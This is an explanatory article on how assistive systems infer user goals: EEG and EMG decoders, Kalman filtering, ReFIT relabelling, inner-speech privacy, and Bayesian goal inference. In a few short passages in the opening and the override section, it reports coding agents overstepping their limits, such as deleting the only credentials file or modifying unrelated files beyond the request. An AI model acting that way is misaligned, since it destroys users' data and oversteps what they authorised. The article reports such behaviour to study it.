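# How assistive AI systems infer what a user wants from sparse signals

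## What an assistant can and cannot see of a person's goal

Assistive AI systems help people do things that are hard or slow for them alone. Examples include robot arms that fetch a cup, wheelchairs that help with steering, cursors controlled by brain activity, and language models that edit a user's files. To be useful, such a system has to estimate what its user wants, often from very little evidence. Engineers call this intent inference, and *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications* (Farhadi, Rabiee et al., 2025) defines it as determining a person's objectives or actions from limited observations. Many of the methods come from robotics and from brain-computer interfaces, which let people control machines with their brain activity. A version of the same problem now arises whenever someone types a request to a language model.

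In a UCLA experiment, a man paralysed from the waist down had to move four blocks across a table with a robot arm. He wore a cap that recorded EEG, the electrical activity of the brain as it reaches the scalp. One program turned the recording into movements, and another used a camera to help him complete the task. *AI Co-Pilot Boosts Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interface by Interpreting User Intent* (2025), the UCLA Samueli engineering school's own account of the experiment, reports that he finished in about six and a half minutes with that help and could not finish without it. The helping program had to infer which block he wanted at any moment from a view of the table and a jittery direction of travel. The bioengineer Eduardo Fernández, who commented on the work in Science Media Centre Spain's *AI used to improve brain-computer interfaces for people with paralysis* (2025), noted that the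 hard part is finding out which goal the person has, because once it is known, the movements that follow are fairly stereotyped and software can assist with them.

Suppose a user types "clean up this file" to a language model that can edit and delete things on her computer. The model receives every word but cannot see whether she wants tidier formatting, fewer lines of dead code, or the old material gone. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) illustrates the risk with a similar request about a folder of five files. A cautious agent and an overeager one both tidy the folder. The cautious agent removes only the obvious trash and asks about the rest. The overeager one also deletes an old settings file that holds the only copy of the credentials for a live system.

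### Goal, signal, command and action

It is easy to confuse four things in cases like these. The *goal* is what the user wants to achieve, which the system cannot observe directly. The *recorded signal* is the raw data from a sensor or keyboard. A *command* is one momentary instruction from the user, as the system receives or decodes it. The *action carried out* is what the machine then does.

| | Goal | Recorded signal | Command | Action carried out |
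|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm under EEG control | The red block in the far corner | Voltages at the scalp | "Left" | The arm moves left and a little forward |
| Arm under joystick control | One bite of food on a plate | Position of the stick | A speed along two directions | The fork turns and approaches the plate |
| Language model with file access | A file that a colleague can read | Typed characters | "Clean up this file" | Edits and deletions |

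*Active Intent Disambiguation for Shared Control Robots* (Gopinath and Argall, 2020) uses separate symbols for the goal, the velocity the user commands, the velocity the assisting software proposes, and the velocity that finally reaches the robot.

The distinction shows where an improvement can help. With EEG, much of the difficulty is in getting from the signal to the command. For example, the man tries to go left, but the decoder, the program that turns his brain signal into a command, outputs "right". With a joystick, the signal and the command are nearly the same, but "left" may still lead towards two different blocks. With a typed message, the words are exact, and nearly all of the uncertainty is about what goal the command serves. A better decoder would therefore have helped the man with the arm a great deal, but it would not help the woman with the file.

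*Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (Javdani, Admoni and colleagues, 2017) gives two reasons why asking users to state their goals often fails with robots. Many goals lie on a continuum, such as where exactly to set down an object or how large a bite to cut, so the user cannot specify them precisely. Earlier research had also suggested that people and robots work together less well when the person must keep saying explicitly what they want.

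### What makes a signal sparse

A signal is sparse when it does little to distinguish between the goals a user might have. It may contain few inputs, vary along few dimensions, be noisy, or arrive with long gaps. Most real interfaces have several of these problems at once.

The easiest limit to count is the number of dimensions a user can control at once. A robot hand can move in three directions and rotate in three more. The joystick in Gopinath and Argall's experiment had only two axes, so they divided these six movements into five modes, and the user pressed a button to change between them. Their other interface, a headrest with three switches, needed seven modes. One switch stepped through the modes, and the other two moved the arm back or forth along the chosen direction. Holding "up" on such a device doesn't show which of two cups at the same height the user wants. A single switch conveys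 even less, because it is either pressed or not, and any further information has to come from the timing.

Each dimension of control is hard to get from EEG. In one quadcopter experiment described in the review *Non-Invasive Brain-Computer Interfaces*, pilots steered along one dimension by imagining moving the left or the right hand, and along another by imagining moving both hands or resting. Meng, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Noninvasive Electroencephalogram Based Control of a Robotic Arm*, got 13 people to reach and grasp with a robot arm by EEG, but only by splitting the task into two successive low-dimensional stages. EEG is also slow. Seven able-bodied participants in *Feasibility and safety of shared EEG/EOG and vision-guided autonomous whole-arm exoskeleton control* started the steps of a drinking task either by EEG or by the electrical signals of eye movement. They had successfully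 started three quarters of the steps by 1.9 seconds using eye movement, and by 4.1 seconds using EEG.

EMG, the electrical activity of muscles, shares some of these problems. Farhadi and colleagues describe such bodily signals as noisy and low in bandwidth, with large differences between users and within the same user over time. Gaze is quick and indicates location well, but people look at many things they do not want. It may work best when combined with another signal. Al-Bander (2026), in *Brain-Computer Interfaces (BCIs) for daily activities*, reports work in which adding eye tracking to EEG made commands easier to tell apart.

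Implanted electrodes ease several of the limits but require surgery. UC Davis Health (2026) reports that a person with severe paralysis from amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement, used a brain-computer interface at home to produce text and move a cursor without researchers present. Implants have also become more stable. Robin Marks, writing for UC San Francisco, reports that a robot-arm interface at the university ran for seven months without adjustment, whereas earlier devices had lasted a day or two. The output can still be narrow. According to *Less is more*, virtually all implanted interfaces for cursor control decode neural activity into a two-dimensional velocity. This velocity is a movement command and does not specify the user's goal.

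A written message, by contrast, can carry almost any content without noise, but it is sparse because of what the writer leaves out. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) calls this instruction underspecification, meaning that the words do not settle which operation to perform, which object to perform it on, or how broad or destructive the operation may be. Across five combinations of coding agent and model, the agent changed the wrong object or went further than the user intended in 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs in which it acted. The benchmark consists of underspecified instructions, so these are not failure rates for everyday work, but they do suggest that agents commonly guess what the user left out.

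A rating is a sparser signal than any message. A thumbs-down comes after the assistant has acted and gives only one bit about the whole answer, so the assistant can't tell from it which part the user disliked.

### From signals to a belief

A system that cannot observe the goal can still hold probabilities over the possible goals and revise them as signals come in. Bayes' rule gives the revision. Take how probable each goal was before the signal, multiply by how probable the signal would be if that were the true goal, and rescale the results so that they add up to one. For a goal *g* and a signal *s*:

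P(g | s) = P(s | g) · P(g) / Σ P(s | g′) · P(g′)

where the sum runs over every goal g′ under consideration. P(g) is the *prior*, how probable each goal is before the user's signal. P(s | g) is the *behaviour model*, the assumed probability of each signal given each goal. The result is the system's *belief*, its current probabilities over the goals, and it serves as the prior for the next signal.

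Suppose a red block on the left and a blue one on the right are equally likely to be the goal. Suppose also the decoder outputs "left" 70% of the time when the man wants red, and 30% of the time when he wants blue. After one "left", red has a weight of 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35 and blue has 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15, so the belief in red is 0.35 / 0.50, or 70%. A second "left" raises it to 84% and a third to 93%. A "right" after that takes it back to 84%.

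The prior matters a good deal when signals are this weak. If the man has mostly been picking up blue blocks and the system starts with an 80% probability on blue, one "left" raises red to only 37%, and a second raises it to 58%. A person who wants something unusual therefore has to give more signals before the system favors the right goal.

The behaviour model is an assumption about the user. Researchers often reduce it to a single number, the rationality parameter beta, which describes how closely signals track the goal. The example also assumes that the decoder's errors are independent. If a loose electrode keeps pushing the output to the left, three "lefts" provide little more evidence than one, and a belief of 93% is far too confident.

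Suppose that people who want tidier formatting and people who want old material deleted are equally likely to type "clean up this file". By the same arithmetic, both goals get the same multiplier, so the message does not change the system's belief about which one the user has. The system can then rely only on its prior, which it has to draw from the file's contents, the earlier conversation and the habits of other users. Reading the message more carefully would not help, but a new signal would, and the system can get one by asking a clarifying question to narrow down the goal before it acts.

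An assistant also needs a rule for when the user gives no input. Gopinath and Argall point out that users of assistive arms often stop because of fatigue, impairment or the need to change modes. They argue that the assistant's belief about the goal should then drift back towards even odds, because a system should not keep relying on outdated information. Under the standard step-by-step Bayesian update, the belief instead drifts towards whatever the built-in model of goal changes favours, so it can shift towards an object without any new input from the user. In 500 simulated trials, both methods identified the right goal about 87% of the time, but that score excluded the periods without input, where the methods differ most. Drifting back towards even odds can also discard useful information, since a person who pauses only to change modes still wants the same object.

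### Withholding help and overriding the user

Once it has a belief, the system must decide what to do with it. In *shared autonomy*, the executed action depends on both the user's command and the copilot, the assisting program that acts alongside the user. Collier, Narayan and Admoni (2025), in *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy*, give the common weighted form:

executed action = α × copilot's command + (1 − α) × user's command

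The parameter α sets how much control the copilot has, from none at α = 0 to full control at α = 1. Many systems raise α as they become more confident about the user's goal.

A system can fail by withholding useful help. Javdani and colleagues tested a method that waited for high confidence before assisting people as they steered a fork on a robot arm towards one of several bites of food. On average, it helped only 31% of the time and took 29.4 seconds to reach its confidence threshold. Users said that turning the fork and getting it near the food took the longest, so the help tended to arrive after most of the work was done. Without enough help, people may give up the task altogether. *Understanding Shared Control for Assistive Robotic Arms* (2023) cites three people who used a robot arm every day but stopped eating with it because of the constant mode changes, and relied on caregivers instead.

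The opposite failure is the *override*, in which the system acts on its own guess when the user wanted something else. This could easily happen with Gopinath and Argall's settings. Their copilot's share of control was capped at 0.7, and with five objects on the table it reached that cap once the most likely object had a probability of 28%. If the user and copilot then push in opposite directions with equal force, the arm moves the copilot's way, even though by the system's own estimate the goal is probably one of the other objects. In practice the copilot's average share was only about a quarter, and most trials succeeded. Among coding agents, an override can go unnoticed because the requested work also gets done. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) found agents modifying unrelated files in up to 21.5% of file-management cases, which a check of the finished task does not catch.

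Reducing wrong help tends to make help later, and the reverse, because the same threshold governs both. In the example with the blocks and even starting odds, a copilot that acts on the first command is wrong 30% of the time. One that waits until either direction leads by three commands is wrong about 7% of the time, but it needs between six and seven commands on average, and the man has no help until then. Moving the threshold alone would not reduce both failures, but better evidence would, as would an action that is useful whichever block he wants.

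How readily an assistant should act on a guess about the user's goal depends on how serious a mistake would be. Deleting a file that has no backup is permanent, whereas a robot arm that starts towards the wrong block can change direction. The scoring guide in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) therefore includes the ambiguity of the request and the reversibility of the agent's actions. Under that guide, "clean it up" counts as permission to tidy the file the agent is already working on. In *Preserving Sense of Agency* (2025), participants had a significantly stronger preference for household robots that put the user's control first when the stakes were high, such as when making a snack for a child with allergies.

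A copilot that correctly guesses a person's goal still has to estimate how much help they want. Collier and colleagues had 24 people guide a robot arm to objects by joystick at different values of α. More assistance improved performance but reduced the participants' sense of agency, their feeling of being in control. The software already knew which object was the target, so wrong guesses about the goal cannot explain the drop. Those participants came from the general population, but *Adaptive Control in Assistive Application* (2024) reports compatible answers from people with limited arm mobility. When asked how much automation they wanted on a scale from 0 to 10, they most often chose the midpoint, and none chose the highest levels. They considered some automation helpful or even essential, but they did not want to depend on a device.

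An assistive system has to decode the user's signal into commands, estimate the goal from them, decide how much to help, return control when the user wants it, and learn from corrections. Its builders then have to test whether it follows the user's intentions or acts in the user's place.

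## Decoding commands from brain and muscle activity

To build a decoder, engineers choose a signal, record labelled examples of it, fit a model to them, smooth the model's output over time, and refit the model once the user has tried it. Labelling is the hard part, because engineers can't observe what a paralysed person intended at a given moment and have to assume what they were trying to do. Speech recognition doesn't have this problem, since someone can listen to a recording and write down the words.

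### Choosing a signal

Some EEG signals depend on an outside stimulus. If several lights flicker at different rates and the user attends to one, that light's rhythm becomes stronger in the EEG over the visual part of the brain. According to *Non-Invasive Brain-Computer Interfaces*, interfaces that use this signal have some of the highest information rates of any EEG interface and can distinguish more than 100 options. They suit spelling better than steering, because the user has to keep attending to a flickering display. Other EEG signals need no stimulus. When people move a hand or imagine moving it, rhythms between about 8 and 30 cycles a second usually weaken over the opposite side of the brain. The user can produce this signal at will, but it offers far fewer distinct commands.

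Implanted electrodes give a much clearer signal because they pick up the firing of nearby brain cells. EMG signals are also fairly clear and need no implant, but the user must still be able to activate the muscle. EMG also reveals a narrower range of information. Meta (2025) emphasises that its EMG wristband detects only muscle output, not signals from the brain.

### Labels from prompted trials

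Researchers usually get labels by telling people what to do and assuming that they do it. In the UCLA experiment with the robot arm, participants saw a text prompt such as "Left Leg" and repeated that action for 20 seconds, then relaxed for two. The researchers labelled each recording with the prompted action. The experiment's paper, *Brain–computer interface control with artificial intelligence copilots* (2025), calls these trials "open loop" in its supplement, because participants saw no result of their efforts.

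A prompt doesn't determine exactly when or how a person moves. *A generic non-invasive neuromotor interface for human-computer interaction* (Kaifosh and Reardon, 2025), the paper behind Meta's wristband, handles the timing with an algorithm that estimates afterwards when each gesture happened. How a person moves is harder to correct for. In *Robotic Exoskeletons to Assist Volitional Motor Control of the Paretic Hand*, Chen (2025) recorded EMG from a healthy person opening and relaxing one hand on verbal cues. At first the person carefully opened it the same way each time. When they stopped paying attention to finger spread or wrist position, the EMG changed a great deal, although the cues, and therefore the labels, were the same.

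The next step is to fit a model to the labelled examples. The UCLA team used a convolutional neural network, a model that finds recurring patterns in the recording. They split the data into five parts and tested the network on each part after training it on the other four. They kept each trial within a single part. Recordings from the same 20-second trial resemble each other, so a network trained on half of a trial would score misleadingly well on the other half.

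### Smoothing commands with a Kalman filter

A decoder that treats each moment separately produces a jittery cursor. A Kalman filter steadies it by combining each new reading with a prediction from the previous ones. It rests on two equations:

x_t = A · x_{t−1} + w_t

y_t = C · x_t + q_t

Here x_t is the velocity the user intends at time t, and y_t is the recorded activity. The first equation describes how the intended velocity depends on its value at the previous time step. The second describes how the recorded activity depends on the intended velocity. The terms w_t and q_t are random noise. Engineers estimate A, C and the amount of noise from the training data.

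At every step the filter predicts the velocity with the first equation, uses the second to work out what activity should accompany it, and then corrects the prediction by part of the difference:

new estimate = prediction + K · (recorded activity − expected activity)

*Human motor decoding from neural signals* (2019) calls the estimates before and after the correction "a priori" and "a posteriori". The correction applies Bayes' rule again, but to a continuous range of velocities instead of two blocks. The factor K, called the gain, is large when the recordings are reliable and small when they are noisy.

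Suppose the filter predicts a velocity of 4 cm per second to the left, with a variance of 1. The new reading taken alone indicates 2 cm per second to the right, with a variance of 3. The gain is then 1 / (1 + 3), so the estimate moves a quarter of the way towards the reading, to 2.5 cm per second left. One bad reading therefore slows the cursor without reversing it, but the filter also delays intended changes of direction. If the user has changed direction and the gain stays at a quarter, the cursor reverses only at the fourth such reading, which takes a fifth of a second at one reading every 50 milliseconds.

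In *A High-Performance Neural Prosthesis Enabled by Control Algorithm Design*, Gilja, Nuyujukian and colleagues (2012) chose the short 50-millisecond interval to reduce the delay in feedback. Activity in the motor cortex, the part of the brain that controls movement, varies with the cursor's position as well as the intended velocity, so an ordinary velocity filter can wrongly decode the effect of position as an attempt to move. Their filter assumes that position affects this activity, and it estimates and removes that effect.

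### Relabelling the data after the first attempt

A first decoder often performs worse than hoped in use, partly because people behave differently once they see the cursor respond. They try to correct its errors, and the training data didn't include the brain activity behind these corrections. Engineers therefore record a second set of data while the user steers with the first decoder. This data is again hard to label, because the cursor's actual path includes the decoder's mistakes.

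Gilja and colleagues solved this with a method called ReFIT, short for "recalibrated feedback intention-trained". They worked with two monkeys that had electrodes in the motor cortex. Each monkey first moved a cursor with its arm, and the researchers fitted a decoder to the arm movements and the brain activity. The monkey then steered the cursor with that decoder. The researchers assumed that the monkey had always wanted to move the cursor straight to the target, so they kept the speed of each recorded cursor movement but rotated its direction towards the target. If the cursor had drifted right at 3 cm per second while the target was directly above it, they relabelled the movement as 3 cm per second upwards. Whenever the cursor was on the target, they labelled its velocity as zero, assuming that the monkey was trying to hold still. They then fitted the final decoder to the relabelled data.

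With this decoder, which also included the correction for position, the monkeys reached targets at least twice as fast as with a standard velocity filter, and performed 75–85% as well as with their own arms. Much of the gain came from better stopping, because the cursor arrived nearly as soon with the older filter but often overshot. On a harder task, with targets anywhere on the screen and two seconds to reach each one, the monkeys succeeded more than 98% of the time, compared with less than 40% with the older filter.

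The assumption of a straight path is sometimes false. In one task, a monkey had to steer around a barrier that appeared in front of the target. Using a decoder trained only on direct reaches, it succeeded on 75% of trials, compared with 77% using its arm. It could do this because the assumption is used only to label the training data. During use, the decoder has no information about the targets and does not pull the cursor towards them. ReFIT therefore improves the command itself, whereas a copilot adds assistance to the command.

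Relabelling can work even when some labels are wrong, if the errors point in different directions and roughly cancel out. They wouldn't cancel out for a user who habitually approached every target along the same curve. Researchers don't fully understand where the improvement comes from, as *Cortical Decoding of Individual Finger Group Motions Using ReFIT Kalman Filter* (2018) acknowledges. In that experiment, monkeys controlling finger movements gained less from ReFIT than earlier studies had found for arm movements. This may be because finger movements contain less noise to begin with.

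A paralysed person cannot make the arm movements used to train the first decoder. Gilja and colleagues tested a substitute in which the monkeys watched a cursor move to targets by itself while both their arms were restrained. The final decoders performed about as well as those that had started from real arm movements. Gilja, Pandarinath and colleagues then adapted the system for two people with ALS, in *Clinical translation of a high performance neural prosthesis* (2015). Two of the three participants in *Cortical control of a tablet computer by people with paralysis* (2018) used ReFIT decoders.

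The relabelling also works without the Kalman filter. In *Real-time brain-machine interface in non-human primates achieves high-velocity prosthetic finger movements* (2022), a neural network with ReFIT training achieved 36% higher throughput (a measure that combines speed and precision) than a ReFIT Kalman filter. The original combination of relabelling and Kalman filter is still used in *Functional electrical stimulation and brain-machine interfaces for simultaneous control* (2026), where a monkey completed at least 375 trials by hand in each session before the researchers fitted the first decoder.

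### Inferring the target afterwards

ReFIT requires the experimenter to know the target, which is easy in a test with one green circle on the screen but impossible when someone is browsing the web. Gilja and colleagues suggested a solution for decoders that can also detect a click. The user was probably moving towards the place they clicked, so the system can relabel the moments before the click as movements towards that place. This method, called retrospective target inference, allows calibration to continue during ordinary use.

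The method assumes that the user meant to select the target they clicked. If the user wanted "n" on an on-screen keyboard and hit the "m" beside it, the label is only slightly wrong, because the two keys lie in nearly the same direction from most cursor positions. A mistaken click on the far side of the keyboard produces a less accurate label, so it would make sense to leave out selections that the user immediately deletes. Attempts that never end in a click provide no labels, and the decoder may need the most improvement on these.

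Gilja and colleagues describe an earlier method that did without the target and estimated intended movements by smoothing the decoder's own output. In one monkey, it slowed the decline in performance over 29 days, but performance never rose above its starting level. They suggest that errors in the first fit carried over because the method had no outside information to correct them.

### Keeping eye movements out of the decoder

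An EEG decoder can also rely on the wrong signal even when the labels are right. People usually look at the target they are trying to reach, and scalp electrodes pick up the voltages that eye movements produce. If "left" always goes with a target on the left, a network can do well in training by detecting eye movements instead of brain activity. A dedicated eye tracker would do this more accurately and for less money.

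The UCLA researchers prevented this in their second calibration task by showing each prompt, such as "Left Leg", at one of eight places around the screen, chosen independently of the prompted action. The cursor could move only along the line between the centre and that place, outwards if the decoder detected the prompted action and back if it detected the opposite one. A participant might therefore look to the upper right while attempting to move the left leg, so a decoder that relied on eye movements would usually be wrong.

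Each target stayed on the screen for seven seconds whether or not the cursor reached it, and the cursor moved for the last five. If success had ended the trial, the easiest actions to decode would have produced the least data. The team then trained on these recordings, combining the network with a Kalman filter that the record of the study's *Data* (2025) describes as ReFIT-like.

They also checked the result by trying to recover the target's position from the network's internal activity. Accuracy on held-out data did not consistently exceed 12.5%, the rate for guessing among eight positions. This is good evidence that the decoder was not relying on signals from the eyes. But the check would not reveal every other signal that the decoder might use instead of brain activity. If a participant tensed their neck whenever the prompt was "Left Leg", for example, a decoder could use that muscle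 signal to identify the action wherever the target was.

### A muscle decoder for people it has never seen

All the decoders above need data from the person who will use them. Kaifosh and Reardon tried to build EMG decoders that work for people who provided no training data. Depending on the task, they collected training data from between 162 and 6,627 people, who wore a wristband with 16 recording channels. Participants moved a cursor with the wrist, made nine finger and thumb gestures, or wrote prompted text as if holding a pen. Labelling the data was easier than with paralysed users because the movements were visible. In the wrist task, motion-capture cameras measured the wrist's angle directly.

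The large sample was necessary because people's muscle signals differ so much. When the researchers trained a separate gesture decoder for each of 100 people, 98% of the participants did best with their own. The participants didn't fall into a few types that a handful of decoders could cover. But training a single decoder on more people steadily reduced its errors on people who weren't in the training data.

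The researchers then tested the decoders on new users who had no meaningful experience with them. The figures are medians.

| Task | New users | With the wristband | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving a cursor to a target | 17 | 1.51 seconds | 0.68 seconds with a trackpad |
| Making prompted gestures | 24 | 0.88 per second | 1.45 per second with a game controller |
| Writing prompted phrases | 20 | 20.9 words a minute | 25.1 words a minute writing on a surface without a pen |

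Every participant completed every trial, but a supervisor coached them during practice, and some who struggled with gestures or handwriting received more coaching during the test. Participants also made wrong gestures with the game controller, so some of the errors were their own rather than the decoder's.

Twenty minutes of a person's own handwriting still improved the handwriting decoder's median performance by 16%, and people with the highest error rates tended to gain most. Tuning the decoder to one person generally made it worse for others.

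A general decoder may be less useful to people whose muscles no longer respond in the usual way. Chen found that people with weakness on one side after a stroke struggle to produce consistent muscle patterns when they cannot feel the resulting movement. She proposed showing them the decoder's predictions as they practise, so that the person and the decoder adapt to each other.

### Ignoring uncertain decisions

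A decoder can be set to ignore low-confidence decisions, a method called rejection. Robertson (2019), in *Toward an Enhanced Understanding of Rejection in Pattern Recognition-Based Myoelectric Control*, studied it for EMG-controlled artificial limbs. The decoder gives each possible movement a confidence score, and if the highest score falls below a threshold, the device does nothing at that moment. For example, an artificial hand with a threshold of 60% would stay still if "open" scored 45% and "close" scored 40%. Rejection makes sense when a wrong movement is worse than a missed one, as it often is with a hand, because the user has to undo the error before trying again.

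Robertson found that control was equally good across a range of rejection thresholds, and that even thresholds outside this range gave better control than no rejection. Rejection worked with several types of classifier. Users behaved and adapted to the controller in the same way with or without it, which suggests that designers can add rejection to an existing decoder without retraining its users.

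### How much information a choice conveys

Accuracy alone is a poor way to compare decoders, because 60% is much more impressive with four options than with two. Researchers often use a formula for the number of bits that one choice conveys, where N is the number of options and P is the probability that the decoder picks the right one:

B = log₂ N + P · log₂ P + (1 − P) · log₂ [(1 − P) / (N − 1)]

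The first term is what a perfect decoder would convey, and the other two subtract what is lost through errors. The formula assumes that all options are equally likely, that errors are spread evenly across the wrong options, and that each choice is independent of the others.

With four options and 60% accuracy:

B = 2 + 0.6 · log₂ 0.6 + 0.4 · log₂ (0.4 / 3) = 2 − 0.442 − 1.163 ≈ 0.395 bits

An error-free choice among four options conveys two bits, so this decoder needs about five choices on average to convey as much, assuming efficient coding. If the user instead repeats the same choice five times and the system takes the most frequent result, breaking ties at random, it picks the right option only about 81% of the time.

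The formula also shows why adding commands can be a mistake. Two commands at 85% accuracy convey 0.39 bits per choice, about the same as four at 60%, and they are easier to use. *The Cybathlon BCI race* (2018) describes how a team prepared two people with tetraplegia for an assistive technology competition. Early attempts with three EEG commands severely reduced accuracy and lengthened race times, so the team switched to two, which the competitors produced by imagining movements of both hands or both feet.

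Rejection can raise the information rate even though it discards choices. Suppose the four-option decoder ignores a quarter of its decisions, and accuracy on the rest rises to 70%. Each accepted choice then conveys 0.64 bits, which averages 0.48 over all attempts, compared with 0.395 without rejection. The rate per minute also depends on how quickly the user can make choices. At one choice every two seconds, 0.395 bits a choice is about 12 bits a minute. Kaifosh and Reardon put the best EEG spelling systems at 100 to 300 bits a minute and their own handwriting decoder at 528.

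### Drift, and people the decoder cannot read

A calibrated decoder usually gets worse with time. Implanted electrodes shift slightly, so they pick up signals from different cells, and brain activity changes as the user learns. *Human motor decoding from neural signals* describes the activity behind similar movements as relatively stable for a few days. Putting an EMG wristband back on in a slightly different place also changes its signal. *Improving motor imagery decoding methods for an EEG-based mobile brain-computer interface* (2026) still lists shifts over time among the main obstacles to using EEG outside the laboratory.

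It therefore matters whether a report of long-term performance used one decoder throughout or retrained it. Gilja and colleagues recorded stable results on 280 days, some more than four years after surgery, but they trained a new decoder each day, so their results show only that the implants kept providing a usable signal. The robot-arm interface at UC San Francisco ran for seven months without adjustment. A compromise is to start from the previous session's settings and refine them, as the tablet researchers did on two days with one participant. The UCLA team retrained their paralysed participant's network on two later days.

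For some people, calibration does not produce a usable decoder. The supplement to *Brain–computer interface control with artificial intelligence copilots* describes two further participants with paraplegia whose EEG did not change enough when they attempted leg movements. The researchers tested them for one day and did not continue. Two other people, one with a spinal cord injury and one healthy, gained control of a cursor in pilot sessions but left for unrelated personal reasons.

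The published results therefore come from one paralysed and three healthy participants, all of whom had signals that the decoder could use. Of the four people with spinal cord injuries the team tried, two did not pass this first step. Four people are too few to estimate how common the problem is, but anyone judging how many patients the system could help has to count those two as well. The researchers emphasise that such people may still be able to control a brain-computer interface. The team had tried only leg movements, and others have used finger movements, word generation and imagined rotation of a cube.

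### Inner speech that the user did not mean to send

More sensitive decoders bring the opposite risk of picking up something the person wanted to keep private. This matters most for speech interfaces, which turn brain activity into words. Users normally have to attempt to speak, which is tiring for people with paralysis, so researchers would like to decode imagined speech instead. As recently as 2023, *Recommendations for promoting user agency in the design of speech neuroprostheses* considered it likely that imagined speech largely bypasses the brain regions that control speaking. If so, an implant in those regions would pick up little of it.

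Kunz, Krasa and colleagues (2025), in *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*, studied four people with electrodes in the motor cortex and found that imagined words produced patterns much like those of attempted words, only weaker. As three participants imagined sentences from a 50-word vocabulary, a decoder got between 14% and 33% of the words wrong. With a 125,000-word vocabulary, tested with two of them, the error rate was 26% for one and 54% for the other. A decoder trained only on attempted speech also recognised imagined speech better than chance, so a device not designed to read inner speech might do so anyway.

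In those tests, participants imagined words on request. To study unprompted inner speech, the researchers had one participant memorise three arrows and then move a joystick in those directions. They expected her to repeat something like "up, right, up" to herself. From activity in a speech area, they could distinguish sequences that differed in a single arrow better than chance. They could not when she had only one arrow to remember, or when she saw the sequence as a line drawing, so the signal is unlikely to reflect planning of the hand movement. The signal was also stronger when they asked her to memorise the arrows as words instead of pictures. A second participant showed a weaker effect.

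In another test, two participants silently counted coloured shapes, and the decoder's numbers tended to rise as they counted. This is still a long way from reading thoughts. When participants thought freely about things like a favourite film quote, most of the output was gibberish. The successful tests involved a few directions or numbers, and the researchers knew roughly which words to expect.

Kunz and colleagues tried two safeguards. The first relies on what they call the motor-intent dimension, a difference in overall brain activity between attempting to speak and only imagining it. This difference was present even in a participant who could no longer speak or move his face. The researchers used examples of both kinds of speech to train a decoder for attempted speech to ignore inner speech, which it did with high accuracy. This does not help users who prefer to communicate by inner speech,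 because their decoder has to respond to it. For them, the researchers added a keyword that the user imagines saying to unlock the system, and the decoder detected it with high accuracy. While the system is unlocked, though, the keyword does not help it distinguish private inner speech from inner speech meant for others.

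## Estimating the goal from a few noisy commands

Even a good decoder outputs only commands, such as a push to the left, so the assistant still has to work out what the user is trying to reach. Designers usually list the candidate goals, give each one a prior, choose a behaviour model, and have the system update its belief with each command. The updating is routine arithmetic. The list and the behaviour model are harder to get right, because the designer has to guess in advance what users might want and how they will go about it.

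### The exponential behaviour model

A person steering a robot arm towards a cup will mostly push towards it, but some pushes go astray. The standard behaviour model therefore makes a command more probable the better it serves the goal:

P(command | goal) ∝ exp(β × how well the command serves the goal)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the model rescales these values to make the probabilities of all possible commands add up to one. Beta (β) is the rationality parameter. At zero, every command is equally likely whatever the user wants, so commands carry no information and the belief stays at the prior. As beta rises, errors become less likely under the model. Suppose the score runs from 1 for a push straight towards the goal to −1 for a push straight away from it. The push towards the goal is then about 7 times as likely as the push away at β = 1, and about 400 times as likely at β =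 3. The 70% decoder in the earlier example with two blocks corresponds to a beta of about 0.42.

Part of the model's background is in psychology. In *Action understanding as inverse planning*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) proposed that people infer each other's goals by running planning in reverse, working back from someone's actions to the goal that would explain them. Their model describes someone moving through a maze who incurs a small penalty for every step until they arrive, and who usually but not always takes the route with the lowest total penalty. In three experiments, people watched animated figures in simple mazes and judged their goals or predicted their next moves. The results supported this account, at least for such simple displays.

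In the planning version, the score is the value function Q, the expected future reward of taking a given action in a given state. If a box stands between the gripper and the cup, the user has to push away from the cup to get around it. That push is evidence against the cup if the score is based on direction, but it can be evidence for the cup under Q, which takes the rest of the route into account. Calculating Q requires a map of the obstacles and a way to plan around them, so many robot systems use direction or distance instead.

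Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) reached a similar formula in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* while studying how taxi drivers choose routes. They wanted to learn the drivers' preferences from 12 weeks of GPS data, but many sets of preferences could explain the same trips. They chose the probabilities that matched the observed mix of roads and turns while otherwise favouring no route over another. The probability of a whole route then rises exponentially with its reward.

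Applying the exponential to whole routes gives different results from applying it to one action at a time. Suppose three routes are equally good, but two of them share their first stretch. The whole-route model gives each a probability of one third. The action-level model splits the probability evenly at the first junction, so the separate route gets 50% and the other two get 25% each. On 7,403 test trips, the whole-route model's top prediction matched 78.8% of the distance driven on average, compared with 77.3% for the action-level model and 72.4% for a model that always predicted the fastest route. Learning drivers' preferences improved predictions more than the choice between the two exponential models did. The action-level model is the natural choice for an arm that receives one push at a time.

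### A worked example with three cups

Suppose three cups are equally likely to be the goal, beta is 1, and each cup's score is the cosine of the angle between the user's push and the direction to that cup. The cosine is 1 when the push points straight at the cup, 0 when it is at right angles, and −1 when it points the opposite way. The user makes one push, then two more identical pushes from the same place.

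| | Cup A | Cup B | Cup C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine | 0.9 | 0.6 | −0.5 |
| exp(cosine) | 2.46 | 1.82 | 0.61 |
| Belief after one push | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.12 |
| Belief after three pushes | 0.70 | 0.29 | 0.01 |

Each value in the third row is the value above it in the second row divided by the sum of that row, 4.89. If the user can push in any direction, the rescaling factor in the behaviour model is the same for every cup and cancels out. With a four-way pad, the factor depends on each cup's position, so the system has to calculate it.

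Three pushes almost rule out cup C but leave cup B with a 29% probability, because A and B lie in similar directions. Raising A to 95% would take ten such pushes from the same place.

A single push at β = 3 gives the same belief as three pushes at β = 1, because tripling the exponent is the same as multiplying by the exponential three times. A designer who overestimates the user's precision therefore makes the system more confident than the evidence justifies. If a copilot starts to help when its belief in a goal reaches 60%, this error alone would make it act after the first push, when the correct belief in A is only 50%.

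Treating correlated noise as new evidence, as in the earlier loose electrode example, has the same effect. If one burst of noise caused all three pushes, the belief in cup A should be 50%, not 70%. The designer can compensate by updating less often or lowering beta. If three readings are fully correlated, using a beta of one third for each gives the right answer.

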